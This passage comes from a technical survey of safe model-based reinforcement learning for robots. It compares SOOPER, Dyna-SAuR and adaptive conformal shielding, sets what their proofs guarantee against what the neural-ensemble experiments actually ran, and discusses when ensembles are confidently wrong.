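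The learner also trains its new policy in simulation, where an episode ends when the fallback would take over. The final reward is a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would collect from there, so the new policy learns to avoid triggering the fallback whenever it can collect more reward by itself. Without these early endings, the learner kept triggering the fallback and incurred higher costs.

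Under SOOPER's theorem, the expected cost of every episode is within the limit with high probability, but the proof appears to have a gap when transitions are random. Suppose, without discounting, that the limit is 10 and an action leads with equal probability to a good state, where the fallback would cost 4, or a bad state, where it would cost 15. The average is 9.5, so the rule permits the action. In the bad state, the robot falls back and incurs a cost of 15, but in the good state it may continue with the new policy and use almost all of its budget of 10. Its expected cost could therefore be about 12.5, which is above the limit.

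The proof averages the fallback's cost over both states, but the robot falls back only in the bad one. Brahmanage and Kumar's soft budget-tracking would avoid this problem by cutting the remaining budget to 4.5 in the good state. The problem also disappears if every action has only one possible outcome.

All the experiments with SOOPER used neural ensembles. In simulation, its average cost over batches of 128 runs stayed within the limits throughout training on five tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the fallback. On the real race car, Wendl and colleagues started from a fallback trained in a simulator and repeated the experiment five times. Measured costs stayed within the limit during learning, and the final policy earned roughly twice as much reward as the fallback. The penalty for uncertainty may have left enough margin that the problem in the proof did not show up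 in these results.

### Learning to avoid uncertainty as well as failure

A safety filter checks each action that a policy proposes and changes it if necessary. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train such a filter entirely inside a learned model. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, counts both crashing and leaving the region where the model is certain as failures. After the robot collects new data, this region can grow and the next filter can be less strict. The cycle resembles safe equilibrium exploration, but uses a neural ensemble instead of a set of next states known to contain the true one.

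The filter divides the available actions with a flat boundary and replaces a forbidden action with the closest permitted one. If it limits a car's throttle to 0.3 and the policy proposes 0.8, the car uses 0.3. With several controls, a flat boundary can separate safe actions from unsafe ones if the controls affect the dynamics linearly.

During training, the filter earns 1 for every simulated step that is both safe and certain, and $-1/(1-\gamma)$ if it fails. Its expected total reward, $Q$, gives a lower bound on the expected time to failure in the model:

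$$\mathbb E[T_{\text{fail}}] \ge \log_\gamma\!\left(\frac{1-(1-\gamma)Q}{2}\right).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a total of 50 corresponds to at least 138 steps and a total of 90 to at least 298. The bound assumes the estimate of $Q$ is correct. A small penalty for strictness keeps the filter from forbidding more than necessary.

This bound applies to the model, and the paper does not prove safety in the real environment. Eisele and colleagues state that safety carries over to that environment only to the extent that the model is accurate throughout the region it treats as certain.

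Dyna-SAuR was tested on a cart that had to reach a goal without dropping its pole, and on a simulated walking robot with 17 state coordinates. Each experiment had ten repetitions and started from a set of recorded data. On the cart task, the method failed at most once per repetition. Across both tasks, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the methods it was compared with. The walking robot's performance soon stopped improving, which suggests that the certain region is hard to enlarge in many dimensions.

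### Margins from past prediction errors

A learner can also set its margin based on its past prediction errors. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand et al., 2025) does this for robots whose friction, mass or other properties change between episodes. Its model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance. The robot refits the weights to recent transitions as it moves, so the predictions can adapt to a slippery floor without retraining.

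The margin comes from conformal prediction. With $t$ past errors and a permitted miss rate of $\delta$, the threshold $\Gamma$ is the error whose rank, counted from the smallest, is

$$\lceil (t+1)(1-\delta)\rceil.$$

For 99 errors and a miss rate of 2%, the threshold $\Gamma$ is the 98th smallest error. If past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, the next error is at most $\Gamma$ with probability at least 98%. Conditions change in this setting, so the method adjusts the threshold over time.

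A shield then checks several proposed actions. If safety is the distance to the nearest obstacle, each action's score is the predicted distance minus $2\Gamma$, which allows for errors in the positions of both the robot and the obstacle. With a threshold $\Gamma$ of 4 centimetres, a predicted distance of 10 centimetres gives a score of 2 and passes, while 7 centimetres gives −1 and fails. If every action fails, the shield picks the one with the highest score, so the robot may still take an action that failed the check.

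The theorem assumes that the threshold has the promised miss rate. The long-run share of steps with a violation is then at most

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ accounts for steps at which the shield can't select a safe action. With a 2% miss rate, the bound allows 20 violations per thousand steps even if $\bar\epsilon$ is zero, and 69 if it is 5%. This is far weaker than a hard constraint. Nor does the miss rate have to be the same everywhere, so most of the misses could occur near obstacles.

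Prediction errors compound with each step, so the shield usually checks only one or two steps ahead. It can therefore miss later dangers, as with the car that could no longer stop before the wall.

Kwon and colleagues tested the method with two simulated robots on four tasks, including under conditions outside the training range. Combined with a training objective that discourages unsafe actions, the shield balanced reward and safety better than six other algorithms. It reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The shield had to check actions on 7% to 29% of steps, and running time rose by 5% to 45%.

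### What the proofs cover and what the experiments ran

The table compares the versions with proofs to the versions that researchers ran with neural networks.

| Method | What the proof covers | Neural network version | Supplied beforehand | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | Gaussian process with an exact maximum over plausible models | Ensemble with a penalty for uncertainty | 200,000 steps without a safety requirement | Fewer than other methods; none with Gaussian processes |
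| SBSRL | Enough Gaussian-process samples to include one close to the truth | Five networks | Recorded data, from a safe policy in the car test | None reported |
| SOOPER | Well-calibrated model and a large enough penalty, but with a gap for random transitions | Ensemble with a chosen penalty | Fallback policy from a simulator or recorded data | None reported |
| Dyna-SAuR | Time to failure inside the model | Ensemble | Recorded data | At most one per repetition on the cart task |
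| Adaptive shielding | Average violation rate, if the error threshold is calibrated | One predictor with adjustable weights | 1,000 episodes from a trained policy | Reduced, not eliminated |

The violation counts exclude any violations during the initial data collection. For its simulated tests, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* even allows an unsafe policy to collect this data. That is acceptable in a simulator or on a supervised test track, but it means that the networks did not learn safely from scratch.

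Researchers use ensembles because the time to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the amount of data. With ten times as many transitions, an update takes about a thousand times as long.

### When an ensemble is confidently wrong

Five networks trained only on dry concrete may all predict that a robot will stop within 10 centimetres on a wet patch where it will slide for 50. Their predictions would then barely differ, so an uncertainty penalty based on disagreement would add almost nothing, and checking all five models would be no safer than checking one. A filter that avoids uncertain regions would not avoid the patch either.

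*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that its ensemble version is a heuristic its theorems do not cover, because nothing guarantees that at least one of the networks is close to the true dynamics. The evidence for it comes from simulation, where five networks were enough to keep the cart within its limit in 25 runs. Larger ensembles stayed further below the limit but earned slightly less reward.

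Wendl and colleagues say that ensembles gave reliable uncertainty estimates in their experiments, and point to methods that recalibrate a model after training. When they added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1, SOOPER stayed within its limits, although its fallback policies had been trained without such disturbances.

Comparisons with versions that use only the average prediction are better evidence that disagreement is useful. On the real car, for example, the version that ignored disagreement had higher costs. But this shows only that disagreement often rises where predictions are poor. To test the objection directly, researchers would have to find situations where the networks agree but are wrong, and measure how often the safety test approves a dangerous action there.

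The same error can occur with a Gaussian process if its kernel is wrong. But its guarantee depends on an explicit assumption, so a designer knows what to check, whereas an ensemble has no comparable condition.

Conformal prediction depends less on the model's confidence, because its margin comes from measured errors. If the robot slides 40 centimetres further than predicted, that error can widen later margins, but it comes too late for the first slide, which may be the one that causes harm. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" when conditions fall outside the method's assumptions or its training data. They recommend using the shield as one of several safety measures, testing it under rare and adversarial conditions, and reporting how often it intervenes.
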